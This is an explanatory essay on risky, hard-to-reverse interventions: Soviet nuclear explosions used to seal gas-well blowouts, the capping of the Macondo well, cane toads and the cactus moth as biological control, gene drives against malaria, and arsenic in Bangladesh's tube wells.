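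The hard part was finding the bore, because nobody had surveyed the lower part of the Urta-Bulak well before it blew out. The crews had to estimate its position with acoustic and electromagnetic instruments, and their final estimate of the distance to it was 35 metres, give or take 10. Using a bigger charge does little to make up for an imprecise estimate, because the reach of an underground explosion grows only with roughly the cube root of its yield, so doubling the reach takes about eight times the yield.

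### The five attempts

The figures below come mostly from Nordyke, with dates from the official Russian list of Soviet nuclear explosions (1996), which corrects two of his.

| Site and date | Yield (kilotons) | Depth | Time since the blowout | Tried first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urta-Bulak, Uzbekistan, 30 September 1966 | 30 | 1,500 m | 34 months | Capping the well and reducing the flow from the surface | Sealed in 23 seconds |
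| Pamuk, Uzbekistan, 21 May 1968 | 47 | 2,440 m | More than a year | Repairs inside the well; hydraulic fracturing from a slanted well | Sealed after seven days |
| Near Mary, Turkmenistan ("Krater"), 11 April 1972 | 14 or 15 | 1,720 m | 23 months | No details published | Sealed |
| Khrestyshche, Ukraine ("Fakel"), 9 July 1972 | 3.8 | 2,483 m | Since 1971 | Ordinary capping methods | Disputed; probably failed |
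| Kumzha, Arctic Russia ("Pirit"), 25 May 1981 | 37.6 | 1,511 m | About 6 months | Dams on a nearby river channel | Failed |

At Urta-Bulak, ordinary methods had made matters worse. The drillers had not yet cemented the lowest 1,000 metres of the steel pipe lining the well, so when crews tried to close the top, gas forced its way into neighbouring wells. The gas was also rich in poisonous hydrogen sulphide.

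The well at Pamuk blocked itself after six weeks and repairs seemed to have worked, but four months later gas began to come up through other holes and through the ground. By the time of the nuclear explosion, so much gas had soaked into the upper rock that it took a week to drain away afterwards. Nordyke reports that this second success gave Soviet scientists great confidence in the method.

He also counts the explosion at Khrestyshche as a success, though he gives almost no detail. Ukrainian accounts contradict him, and the explosion more likely failed than succeeded. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Nuclear explosions in Soviet-era Ukraine*, gas mixed with rock burst from a crater around the well 20 seconds after the blast, and crews needed several more months to stop it by standard methods. That article lists Wikipedia among its sources, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the encyclopedia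 article *Operation Fakel* cites a conference abstract from Ukraine's Main Centre of Special Monitoring, which found that the explosion did not achieve its goal.

Nobody has published a reason for the failure. Nordyke infers from the small yield that the engineers believed they knew the well's position precisely and had drilled very close to it. A 3.8-kiloton charge reaches about half as far as a 30-kiloton one, so a modest error in the estimated position could have caused the failure.

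Nordyke and Russian researchers agree that the last attempt failed. Biblin, Khramtsov and colleagues (2022), in *Radiation situation at the “Pirit” peaceful underground nuclear explosion site*, blame "technical miscalculations" without explaining them. Nordyke suspects poor data on the well's position. One of the four special wells drilled to deal with the accident was meant to locate the runaway bore at a relatively shallow depth, which supports his view.

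The explosion at Kumzha may also have done harm. Biblin and colleagues put the flow at just over 800,000 cubic metres a day before the blast and 1.7 million after. Managers of the nature reserve that now includes the site told the environmental group Bellona that the blast had multiplied the places where rock ruptured and condensate, a light oil, leaked out. But Nordyke puts the original flow at 2.6 million cubic metres a day, and if he is right, there is no evidence that the flow doubled. Crews finally shut the well in 1987 by drilling inclined wells to it.

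Nordyke's count is therefore four successes in five attempts, though three is more probable. Either count gives little basis for predicting whether a sixth attempt would work. Three successes in five are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and the wells differed in rock, pressure and how precisely their locations were known.

### What is known about contamination

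The Russian atomic energy ministry reported that all five explosions stayed contained and that later surveys found no radioactivity above background at the surface. The ministry was reporting on its own country's programme, but the claim is plausible because the charges were so deep. The Soviet explosion that leaked at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in April 1966 had a yield of only 1.1 kilotons but was just 161 metres down. After adjusting for yield, even the shallowest well charge was nearly three times as deep. The Azgir leak came five months before the Urta-Bulak explosion, so the engineers had recent evidence that containment could fail.

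The best published measurements come from Kumzha, the site of the clearest failure. In 2021, Biblin and colleagues took 208 radiation dose readings there and found only natural levels. They found no patches of radioactive caesium and little tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, in the water. They took no soil samples because rubble covers the site. The radioactive material is still in the rock, and Russian law classifies such places as permanent radioactive waste. The team recommended regular monitoring, a protected zone and warning signs, all of which will have to be maintained permanently to keep people safe.

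The visible damage there is ordinary oil pollution. Hydrocarbons still seep from craters into ponds behind a dam, and the researchers describe slicks along the banks and a strong smell of oil. Environmentalists have also warned that gas from the field is radioactive, according to The Barents Observer's *Renewed extraction at catastrophe gas field*. The 2021 survey can't confirm or rule this out, because it covered the surface and not the gas below.

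Much less is known about Khrestyshche, where the authorities classified the contamination data. The well was three kilometres from a village. Officials evacuated the residents without telling them what was planned and let them return half an hour after the blast. The residents found broken windows and damaged walls.

### Macondo, and why the government ruled out a nuclear charge

The Macondo well lay under about 1,500 metres of water, some 80 kilometres from the Mississippi delta. It blew out on 20 April 2010, destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, did not stop the flow. In late May BP pumped heavy mud into the well to force the oil back, but this operation, called Top Kill, also failed. Estimates made that summer put the flow at 50,000 to 55,000 barrels a day.

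Some people proposed copying the Soviet engineers at Macondo. A task force assembled by the energy secretary, Steven Chu, dismissed the idea out of hand, and a senior official called it "crazy," according to Nautilus' *How Nuclear Explosions Were Used to Save the Environment*. The better argument in the same article is that an explosion might have destroyed the well without sealing it, making it impossible ever to close. There was also a diplomatic objection, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified, will outlaw peaceful nuclear explosions if it enters into force, as the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes.

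A nuclear charge would also have saved little work. It needs a slanted hole that passes within tens of metres of the runaway bore, and BP was already drilling two such holes as relief wells, which crews steer into the damaged well to fill it with mud and cement. Once a relief well is close enough for a nuclear charge, crews need to drill only a little further to reach the damaged well and seal it the ordinary way. The nuclear method's only real advantage is that it tolerates a near miss. That mattered in 1966, when nobody knew exactly where the bore was, but much less in 2010, when drillers could use magnetic instruments to find a well's steel casing.

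### Dispersants

While the oil flowed, responders applied about seven million litres of dispersants, chemicals that break oil into droplets small enough to stay mixed in the water. Aircraft and boats sprayed most of this on surface slicks, but crews also injected nearly three million litres at the wellhead, which nobody had done before in a real spill. Responders could not remove the chemicals once they had mixed with the sea, though they could stop adding more. In late May the Environmental Protection Agency and the Coast Guard ordered BP to cut its use of dispersants sharply.

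Dispersants reduce some risks and increase others by keeping more oil below the surface. That oil is less likely to coat birds and marshes or give off fumes where people are working, but more of it reaches animals living in the water. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in *The Use of Dispersants in Marine Oil Spill Response* (2020) and judged dispersants useful in some spills, since they can shrink slicks and reduce workers' exposure to harmful vapours. In laboratory tests, oil at low and moderate concentrations was no more toxic with dispersant than without it, but at high concentrations the treated oil appeared more toxic. Studies of people who worked on the Macondo spill could not clearly separate the effects of the dispersant from those of the oil.

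Scientists are still uncertain how much the injections at the wellhead achieved. Oil and gas leaving a well at high pressure break into droplets anyway, and nobody measured the droplets at the source with and without the chemical. The decision was defensible as an emergency experiment, but the responders ran it on such a large scale and measured so little at the wellhead that scientists later had to rely heavily on models to judge it.

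### Why closing the valve might have made things worse

After Top Kill failed, BP prepared a capping stack, an assembly of valves to fit on top of the failed blowout preventer. Shutting the valves would stop the leak at once, but it would also raise the pressure inside a well that might be broken below the seabed.

The fear centred on rupture disks built into one of the well's steel liners. BP's engineers suspected that some had burst in the first explosion, which would explain where the Top Kill mud had gone. If so, closing the top of the well would push oil out through the holes and into the rock about 2,700 metres below sea level. The sediments there were weak, and through much of the well the fluid pressure in the rock was only about 600 pounds per square inch (psi) below the pressure that would split it. A crack could then spread up to the seabed and release oil where no cap could reach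 it.

Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues served on the government team that assessed this danger, and they describe its work in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (2012). It had happened elsewhere, including off Santa Barbara in 1969 and in the North Sea in 2008. Layers of sand can stop such a crack, but the team found too little sand around Macondo to rely on. One industry expert feared that the seabed around the well would liquefy and swallow the blowout preventer, according to *Capping Stack*, a page from the International Association of Drilling Contractors. A petroleum engineer said of the worst case that "nobody has the technology to handle that" (Los Angeles Times, *BP starts crucial pressure test on gushing oil well*, 2010).

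### Shutting the well in stages

In early July Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, let BP install the stack but not close it. BP and the government then agreed to treat the closure as a test, with pressure as the measure of whether the well was intact. A leak below the seabed would keep the pressure low. They fixed the limits in advance:

| Pressure after closing | Likely meaning | Agreed action |
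|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Oil is escaping underground | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | A slow leak, or a reservoir more depleted than expected | Keep closed for up to 24 hours and find out which |
| Above 7,500 psi | The well is intact | Keep closed for at least 48 hours |

On 15 July crews closed the valve in steps, pausing ten minutes between them. Several hours after the last step, the pressure was about 6,600 psi, which was in the inconclusive range.

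BP argued for leaving the well shut, but the government at first planned to reopen it after 24 hours because it might be leaking. That night the team built a computer model of the reservoir to check whether an intact well could give such a reading, and found that it could if the blowout had drained more oil than anyone had assumed. The model relied on reservoir data from BP, and its match with the reading did not rule out a leak. The match was still enough for the government to keep the well closed provisionally, and officials reviewed that decision every 6 hours at first, then every 12, and later every 24.

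Survey ships meanwhile ran up to four seismic lines a day to look for oil collecting under the seabed, and remotely operated vehicles monitored the wellhead. Dittrick wrote in the Oil & Gas Journal that on 19 July the pressure had risen slowly to 6,792 psi and a federal spokesman reported a seep near the well. The monitoring found no sign that the well was leaking, and the well stayed shut until crews began filling it with mud and cement on 3 August.

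Offshore's *Officials dictate extreme caution in Macondo 'capping stack' test* reported that if the well were reopened, oil might run freely into the Gulf for three or four days before the collection ships could take it again. At 50,000 barrels a day, that is 150,000 to 200,000 barrels. The government's first and apparently more cautious plan would have spilled this oil needlessly, since the well was sound. That was still a small loss to risk for the sake of keeping options open, when the alternative was a leak that nobody could close.

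### What made the nuclear charge defensible in 1966

At Urta-Bulak the engineers had spent almost three years on other methods, some of which had spread the gas to new places. They had no valve to close and did not know precisely where the lower bore lay. The well was about 80 kilometres from Bukhara, so a failed shot would have put fewer people at risk than in most places. Each day of waiting meant losing another 12 million cubic metres of gas, and the engineers were unlikely to learn anything new. None of this made success likely, since nobody had tried to close a well with a nuclear charge before, but the alternative was very bad.

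In 2010 BP had a cap that it could reopen, two relief wells being drilled, and ships that could collect part of the oil. If a nuclear charge had wrecked the bore, BP would have lost all three options. The sediments around Macondo were also so close to fracturing that just closing a valve on the well was thought capable of cracking them.

Remoteness and the failure of other methods are stronger justifications for the nuclear charge at Urta-Bulak than for the later Soviet ones. The well near Mary was losing 700,000 cubic metres of gas a day, about 6% of the flow at Urta-Bulak. The Khrestyshche well was near a village. At Kumzha, engineers fired the charge after about six months. Inclined drilling was able to close that well, although it took another six years.

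## Releasing living things against pests: cane toads, cactus moths and gene drives

A toad or an insect released against a pest spreads on its own, unlike a nuclear charge in a gas well. Biologists use the term *biological control* for reducing a pest with its living enemies, which usually come from another country. This method brought the cane toad to Australia, but it also cleared prickly pear cactus from most of an area about the size of the United Kingdom.

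### The cane toad in Queensland

White grubs, the larvae of native beetles including the greyback, had been killing sugar cane in Queensland since the 1880s by eating the roots. By 1935, entomologists at the state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations had spent about 25 years testing insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and other remedies. Some showed promise but were too expensive or hard to obtain, and others did not work, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, a factsheet from an Australian pest-research centre.

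The cane toad, a large South American species, seemed to have solved a similar problem in Puerto Rico. In 1931 Raquel Dexter examined the stomachs of 300 toads there, and the next year she reported the results to a congress of sugar technologists. Scarab beetles made up 43.3% of the food, and the beetles whose grubs attack cane made up more than a quarter. Wolcott gives these figures in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now* and calls the toad an extraordinary success, because white grubs had almost stopped being a problem in the lowland cane fields.

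Stomach contents show that toads eat beetles, but not that they eat enough to reduce beetle numbers. The web page *Of Toads and May beetles* cites a 1984 argument by W. J. Freeland that extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936 caused the decline in Puerto Rico's beetles, and adds that the data are too limited to show whether the toads worked. Queensland's beetles were also different species from Puerto Rico's. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* points out an obvious weakness in the plan, which is that toads hunt on the surface, while the grubs live underground and the adults fly.

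Reginald Mungomery, a bureau entomologist, brought 101 toads from Hawaii in June 1935. They bred in an enclosure near Gordonvale, and on 19 August, about eight weeks after the first toads arrived, the bureau released 2,400. Historians have found no sign that anyone first checked whether the toads would eat the local beetles, or what would happen to native animals that ate the toads. A feeding trial would have needed only some toads, some beetles and a few weeks. Growers had lived with the grubs for half a century, so waiting another season would have meant one more year of ordinary losses.

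Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. Other scientists called him "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of bias, but he persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but the State Library of Queensland quotes a newspaper report from 29 November in which cane growers were already protesting against it. The growers and the bureau lobbied the Queensland government, which pressed the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. He lifted the ban in September 1936, and releases resumed throughout the sugar districts.

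The ban came too late to undo the release, since toads were already loose around Gordonvale, Cairns and Innisfail. Keeping the ban would probably have slowed their spread, but stopping it would have required hunting down every toad.

The toads failed to control the beetles and may even have helped them. Goannas (monitor lizards) eat cane beetles, and Cane Toads in Oz's *Debunking myths about cane toad impact* argues that the toads poisoned the goannas.

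### What the toads did to native predators

Cane toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia. Their poison kills many of the animals that try to eat them. Biologists did not publish the first survey of the damage until 1975, forty years after the release.

The best long-term evidence comes from *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021). Earlier studies had found that numbers of yellow-spotted monitor lizards fell by more than 90% after toads arrived. To see whether the monitors recover, the team counted them at 24 sites across tropical Australia, some without toads and some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. Most of the invaded sites showed no sign of recovery. The team compared different places at one time instead of following each place for decades, so other differences between the sites could explain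 part of the result. But the toads' role in the initial collapse is well established, because monitors that researchers had trained to avoid toads suffered less.

Lace monitors, a similar species on the east coast, were largely unaffected at 21 other sites. Pettit and colleagues suggest that the lace monitors had more small mammals to eat and so less need to try toads.

The toads' effects on other animals also vary by species and place. At Danggu Geikie Gorge in Western Australia, local Bunuba people had seen no dead crocodiles on the river between 2011 and 2017. After the main wave of toads reached the gorge in 2019, rangers found 60 dead freshwater crocodiles, about a third of the estimated population, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. But *Taking the bait* notes that toads have hardly affected some other crocodile populations.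 In *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, none of the native frogs studied was less common at the end than at the beginning.

### The cactus moth, in Australia and in America

Queensland's scientists had good reason to be confident in 1935, because they had just seen biological control succeed. Settlers had brought prickly pear to Australia, and by the 1920s it covered 24 million hectares. Ploughing spread the plant, because broken pieces take root, and many owners abandoned their land.

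The remedy was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars hollow out prickly pear pads. Australia imported it in 1926, and between 1927 and 1931 the programme released about 2.2 billion eggs, according to *Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia*. Within ten years the moth had removed 90% of the cactus across millions of acres, with help from cochineal bugs, which also feed on it.

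The moth eats almost only cacti, and cacti are native only to the Americas, so Australia had no native relatives of the weed for it to attack. *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions* finds no recorded harm to other plants from any cactus control agent outside the Americas, despite a century of releases.

The same diet makes the moth dangerous in places with native cacti. *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* recounts that people released it on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 to clear cactus, some of it native, from cattle land. It turned up in Florida in 1989, and nobody knows whether it crossed the sea by itself or travelled with traded plants. By December 2024 it occupied 7.3 million acres (about 30,000 square kilometres) of Texas, according to researchers at UT Austin. Mexico, which has millions of hectares of wild prickly pear and a cactus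 crop worth over $200 million a year, is next in its path. The moth's advance has slowed in south Texas, perhaps because parasites of native cactus moths have begun to attack it.

The success of the Australian release encouraged others to use the moth elsewhere, though the release itself did not cause this harm. They mistakenly attributed the good result to the moth alone, when it depended just as much on Australia having no native cacti.

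People can sometimes reverse the spread of an insect if they find it early. The cactus moth reached two small Mexican islands in 2006 and 2007, and the government eradicated it there. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* describes how workers removed host plants, set traps and released sterile moths. Nobody has a comparable way of clearing the moth from the American mainland, so the Texas researchers plan to release a parasitic wasp that attacks its caterpillars. That will be another irreversible introduction, though the researchers and their partners spent 15 years developing the programme and believe the wasp will attack only this moth.

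### How often control agents do harm

Cane toads are famous because their release went wrong. Hardly anyone outside the field can name an insect that was released against a weed and caused no trouble, so a list of well-known cases makes biological control look more dangerous than it is.

A count of all releases, good and bad, is a better guide. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) counted 512 species, mostly insects, that people had released against weeds up to May 2012, and searched for every record of one attacking a plant other than its target.

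| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Feeding, but no lasting decline in the plant's population | 39 | 7.6% |
| Harm to a plant's population | 4 | 0.8% |

The four harmful agents were the cactus moth and three beetles that attack thistles. All the plants they seriously harmed were close relatives of their target weeds.

The 0.8% figure is probably too low, for several reasons. One is that the total includes insects that died out after release and so had no chance to do harm. Suckling and Sforza quote a figure of about 61% for the share of agents that establish themselves. At that rate, about 312 agents established themselves, and 4 of them, or 1.3%, did serious harm.

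The larger problem is that most programmes did little to check for damage afterwards. Suckling and Sforza admit this, but think that people would probably have noticed a plant population collapsing. That is less plausible for an obscure herb than for a showy cactus. If scientists had looked carefully at only a quarter of the established agents, and all four harmful ones were among them, the rate would be 4 in 78, or about 5%. This is probably too pessimistic, since scientists are more likely to study an agent that is already causing concern. The true figure is uncertain, but even 5% would mean that serious harm is unusual.

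The share of agents that cause harm is also a poor measure of total harm, because one or two species may cause most of it. The cactus moth is one of 512 agents, but about 87 native cactus species are likely targets. Benefits are also uneven. In New Zealand, 24% of the cases gave a clear benefit against the weed, and two had very large effects.

The count covers only enemies of weeds, so it doesn't apply to the cane toad either. Most plant-eating insects can feed on just one or two plant families, while a cane toad will eat almost any small animal it can swallow. The assumed risk of releasing a general predator should therefore be much higher than 0.8%, though how much higher is hard to say.

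### Testing an insect before release

Host-range testing is the main defence against introducing another insect like the cactus moth where it would do harm. Researchers first collect a possible control agent in the weed's home country and identify it precisely. They then list the plants to test, starting with the weed's closest relatives and continuing to more distant ones. They also include crops and rare native plants.

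In quarantine, the researchers run a no-choice test, shutting the insects in with one test plant at a time so that they must eat it or starve. If the young cannot grow up on it, the plant is probably safe. If they can, the researchers run a choice test, offering that plant beside the weed to see where the insects feed and lay their eggs. They may also put test plants outdoors in the insects' home country, where the insects can fly away. Regulators then compare the damage expected from the insects with the damage the weed is already doing.

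Caged insects usually accept more plants than free ones do, so cage tests tend to exaggerate the danger. Strict regulators may therefore reject a safe insect and leave the weed to spread. The tests can also miss a danger if the released insects differ from the tested ones. New Zealand approved a moth against gorse after testing one population, then released a mixture of two populations with different diets. The damage was minor, and the country now requires importers to release insects only from tested sources.

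Suckling and Sforza found no harm to plant populations from any agent released after 1988. Better testing is probably part of the reason, but recent releases have also had less time to cause visible damage.

Testing also protects only the plants that people care about. Before American officials released a thistle-eating weevil in 1969, tests had shown it was safe for crops. The damage to native thistles was predictable, but officials gave it little weight compared with the benefit to grazing land. Suckling and Sforza say regulators would refuse the same release today.

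### How a gene drive spreads

Biologists can now change a pest's genes in a way that spreads through the population by itself. An animal usually has two copies of each gene and passes one, at random, to each offspring, so a gene that one parent carries in a single copy reaches about half the young. A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that is passed to more than half of them.

The usual method uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, the drive cuts the ordinary gene on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome that carries the drive as a template, which copies the drive across. If this works with probability *P*, an animal with one copy passes the drive to a fraction (1 + *P*)/2 of its young, or 95% when *P* = 0.9.

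Suppose a fraction *q* of all copies of the gene are the drive, and animals mate at random. Then *q*² of the animals have two copies of the drive and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. The drive's share in the next generation is *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + *P*)/2, which simplifies to *q* + *Pq*(1 − *q*). Under ordinary inheritance *P* is zero, so the share does not change.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive with *P* = 0.9 |
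|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

The table applies to a drive that does its carriers no harm and leaves the ordinary gene intact when copying fails. Real drives usually do some harm. If carriers leave only *f* times as many offspring as other animals, a rare drive still spreads when *f*(1 + *P*) is greater than 1. With *f* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.5, its share grows by a factor of 1.35 each generation, or about twentyfold in ten generations, as long as it stays rare. An ordinary gene that did the same harm would shrink to about a third of its starting share in that time. Gene drives can therefore spread traits that natural selection would normally remove.

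Real drives also create resistance. When the cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, the repair usually leaves a mutated sequence that the drive can't recognize. Some scientists hoped this would keep an escaped drive from spreading far.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) tested that hope with computer simulations in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*. They released 15 carriers with a 10% disadvantage into a population of 500. Resistance stopped the drive from taking over completely, but the drive and the resistant mutations together still altered most of the population on average, even when copying worked only 15% of the time. When copying worked half the time, releasing ten animals was almost certain to start an invasion. The drive's average peak stayed below 10% only if more than half the population was already resistant.

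They then divided the animals into five groups of 100. With just one migrant every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was nearly certain to escape the group where it started. A small field trial of such a drive could therefore spread it through the whole species.

These results come from models that leave out most of a species' ecology. They also cover only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses one might kill off its carriers locally before any migrate.

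### Esvelt's doubts, and drives meant to die out

Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists behind that model, had helped propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) warned that self-sustaining drives used in conservation could spread accidentally. New Zealand wanted to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050 and was reportedly considering gene drives. But possums are native to Australia, where a few stowaways could carry the drive to animals that nobody wants to remove. The cactus moth caused the same problem when it spread from places where people wanted less cactus to places where they wanted to keep it.

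Several gene drive designs are meant to stop spreading on their own. In a split drive, the gene for the cutting enzyme sits in a different place in the genome from the part that gets copied. The enzyme's gene is inherited normally, so it gradually disappears and the copying ends. A daisy-chain drive extends this idea with a series of elements. The first drives the second and the second drives the third, but nothing drives the first. The first disappears, then the second, and finally the third stops spreading.

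Other drives spread only once their carriers exceed a certain share of the population, so a few migrants would not be enough to start one in a neighbouring population. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled several such drives in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. All these designs need larger or repeated releases, which are hard to pay for across a continent. A rare rearrangement that joined the separate elements of a daisy chain could also make it self-sustaining.

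### The case for accepting the risk against malaria

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. Despite their warnings, Noble and colleagues thought self-sustaining drives were suitable for preventing malaria, because the aim there is to reach every wild population of the mosquito.

Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, is developing gene drives to suppress malaria mosquitoes. Its main drive disrupts the gene *doublesex* and leaves females with two disrupted copies unable to lay eggs. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that this drive controlled mosquitoes in large cages over a year, and that a newer version, which also produces mostly males, eliminated caged populations in results published in December 2025. The researchers say other insects could fill the mosquitoes'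 place in the food chain. Cage trials can test whether a drive works and whether resistance appears quickly, but not how the drive would behave among billions of wild insects.

This is a much stronger case than Queensland's, because the harm from waiting is enormous and researchers have spent years testing the remedy before any release. That harm includes only the deaths the drive would prevent, not all 610,000. If it would prevent a fifth of them, each year of delay would mean about 120,000 more deaths.

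Other methods also keep improving. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* describes a fall in the country's reported malaria deaths from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, after a national distribution of bed nets and a wider vaccination programme. One year does not establish a trend, but nets and vaccines may achieve a great deal, and a gene drive has to improve on that.

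### Who decides

No country can keep a self-sustaining gene drive within its borders. Charles Mugoya, who works on regulation for Target Malaria, made this point in The Star's *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (2025) and argued that the affected countries must reach a consensus. Both forms of the unilateralist's curse apply, because one optimistic government could expose all its neighbours to the drive, but if every neighbour had to agree, a single worried government could block it.

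Official African bodies have mostly supported gene-drive research. In 2018 an African Union expert panel called gene-drive mosquitoes a promising option, and ministers later endorsed that view, according to an article published by the health agency Unitaid.

Target Malaria had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 when the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a small release of genetically modified mosquitoes in July 2025. On 11 August the team released the mosquitoes, which produce mostly male offspring but do not contain a gene drive, according to its statement in Pulse Ghana's *Here's why Capt. Traoré banned Bill Gates-backed 'modified mosquito' project*. Later that month the military government halted the work, sealed the laboratories and ordered the remaining samples destroyed. It has since ended the project, citing biosafety, limited results and scientific sovereignty.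 The biosafety objection is weak for the August release, because those mosquitoes could not drive their modification through the wild population, but it makes more sense for the later stages that the release was preparing for.

UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reports that Uganda's virus institute is studying the same kind of non-drive mosquitoes in containment. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to work on common rules at a workshop the WHO helped organize. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, but Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030.

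Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease-control agency, has asked who would be liable for harm from a gene-drive release, and whether anyone could stop it. One proposed way to stop a drive is to release a second one that overwrites the first. But *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave engineered genes in the wild population permanently, and the second drive would also have to spread through every country the first had reached.

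## Tube wells in Bangladesh: clean water that contained arsenic

A tube well is a pipe about 5 cm wide, sunk into the ground, with a hand pump on top. A shallow one costs $200 or less, and its owner can stop using it at any time. From the 1970s, aid agencies, the government and millions of families in Bangladesh sank these wells to replace ponds that spread disease. The water in between a quarter and a third of the wells contained dangerous amounts of arsenic. Smith, Lingas and Rahman called this the largest poisoning of a population in history in their 2000 paper, *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*.

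Each step in this case was small, unlike bombing a reactor or releasing toads. The mistake became hard to reverse because people had sunk millions of wells before the first victims fell ill.

### How the wells spread

Pond water in Bangladesh often carried bacteria from human waste. In the 1970s diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 babies, about a quarter of all infant deaths, according to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011). Groundwater contains far fewer microbes because soil filters it.

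UNICEF worked with Bangladesh's public health engineers and paid for up to a million wells from 1972. Families bought most of the others, because a well in the yard was convenient and a status symbol. *Toxic torts*, by the geographers Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, puts the total at about 12 million by the early 2000s, 90% of them privately owned. By then roughly 95% of rural people drank from tube wells.

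### Where the arsenic came from, and why nobody looked for it

The arsenic is natural. Rivers carried it from the Himalayas in sediment, where it clings to grains coated with iron oxide, essentially rust. USGS's *An overview of arsenic mass-poisoning in Bangladesh and West Bengal, India* (2000) lists three theories of how it gets into the water. Most geochemists now favour the theory that microbes feeding on buried plant matter use up the oxygen underground, which causes the iron oxide to dissolve and release its arsenic. Wells about 10 to 70 metres deep are the worst affected, while those deeper than 150 metres are mostly safe.

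Arsenic in water has no colour, taste or smell. UNICEF usually says in its defence that standard water tests at the time did not include arsenic, and that nobody had ever found it in this kind of geological formation.

The illness is also slow to appear. According to Smith and colleagues, skin lesions typically appear about 10 years after first exposure, and cancer after more than 20. In northern Chile, which had a similar problem, deaths kept rising for 40 years after the worst exposure began. So for roughly its first decade, the well programme would have looked like a complete success, even to someone closely watching the villagers' health.

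### Sixteen years from the first patients to national testing

The dates below come mostly from Smith and colleagues.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identifies arsenic skin lesions in patients from the Indian state of West Bengal, who drank from tube wells |
| 1987 | Doctors have identified several patients from neighbouring Bangladesh |
| 1992 | The British Geological Survey tests Bangladeshi groundwater for 31 trace elements, but not arsenic |
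| 1993 | Tests confirm arsenic in wells in western Bangladesh |
| 1997 | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares a "major public health issue" |
| 1998 | A new British survey finds that 35% of 2,022 water samples exceed the national limit |
| 1999 | The government begins testing wells across the country |

Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with painful growths on his hands and feet, brought a negligence claim in London against the surveyors' parent body over the 1992 survey. It replied that the survey had been about irrigation and that it owed him no duty of care. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim in 2006. According to a summary of *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, the judges thought it would be very hard to show that the surveyors should have questioned the accepted view that testing for arsenic was unnecessary.

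That settles who was legally liable, but it doesn't show that the orthodoxy was sensible. UNICEF's defence is reasonable for 1972 but much weaker for 1992, when doctors had known for nine years about arsenic in wells just across the border, in the same river delta.

The WHO recommends no more than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre of water, and Bangladesh allows 50. *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma* reports that a survey published in 2001 concluded that 35 million people were drinking water above the Bangladeshi limit and 57 million above the WHO's. By 2012–2013 the figures had fallen to 20 million and 40 million, according to *Groundwater arsenic and education attainment in Bangladesh*.

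### How many people the arsenic has killed

The most detailed evidence on deaths comes from the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study (HEALS), which has followed more than 10,000 adults in rural Araihazar since 2000. In 2010 its researchers attributed about one in five of the deaths recorded in the study to arsenic. People whose water contained more than 150 µg/l of arsenic died at a rate nearly 70% higher than those whose water contained less than 10 µg/l.

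Economists doubted this figure. In *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) point out that the cleaner wells in Araihazar are in richer villages, where households own 42% more assets. Richer people tend to live longer anyway, so poverty probably caused some of the deaths that the study attributed to arsenic.

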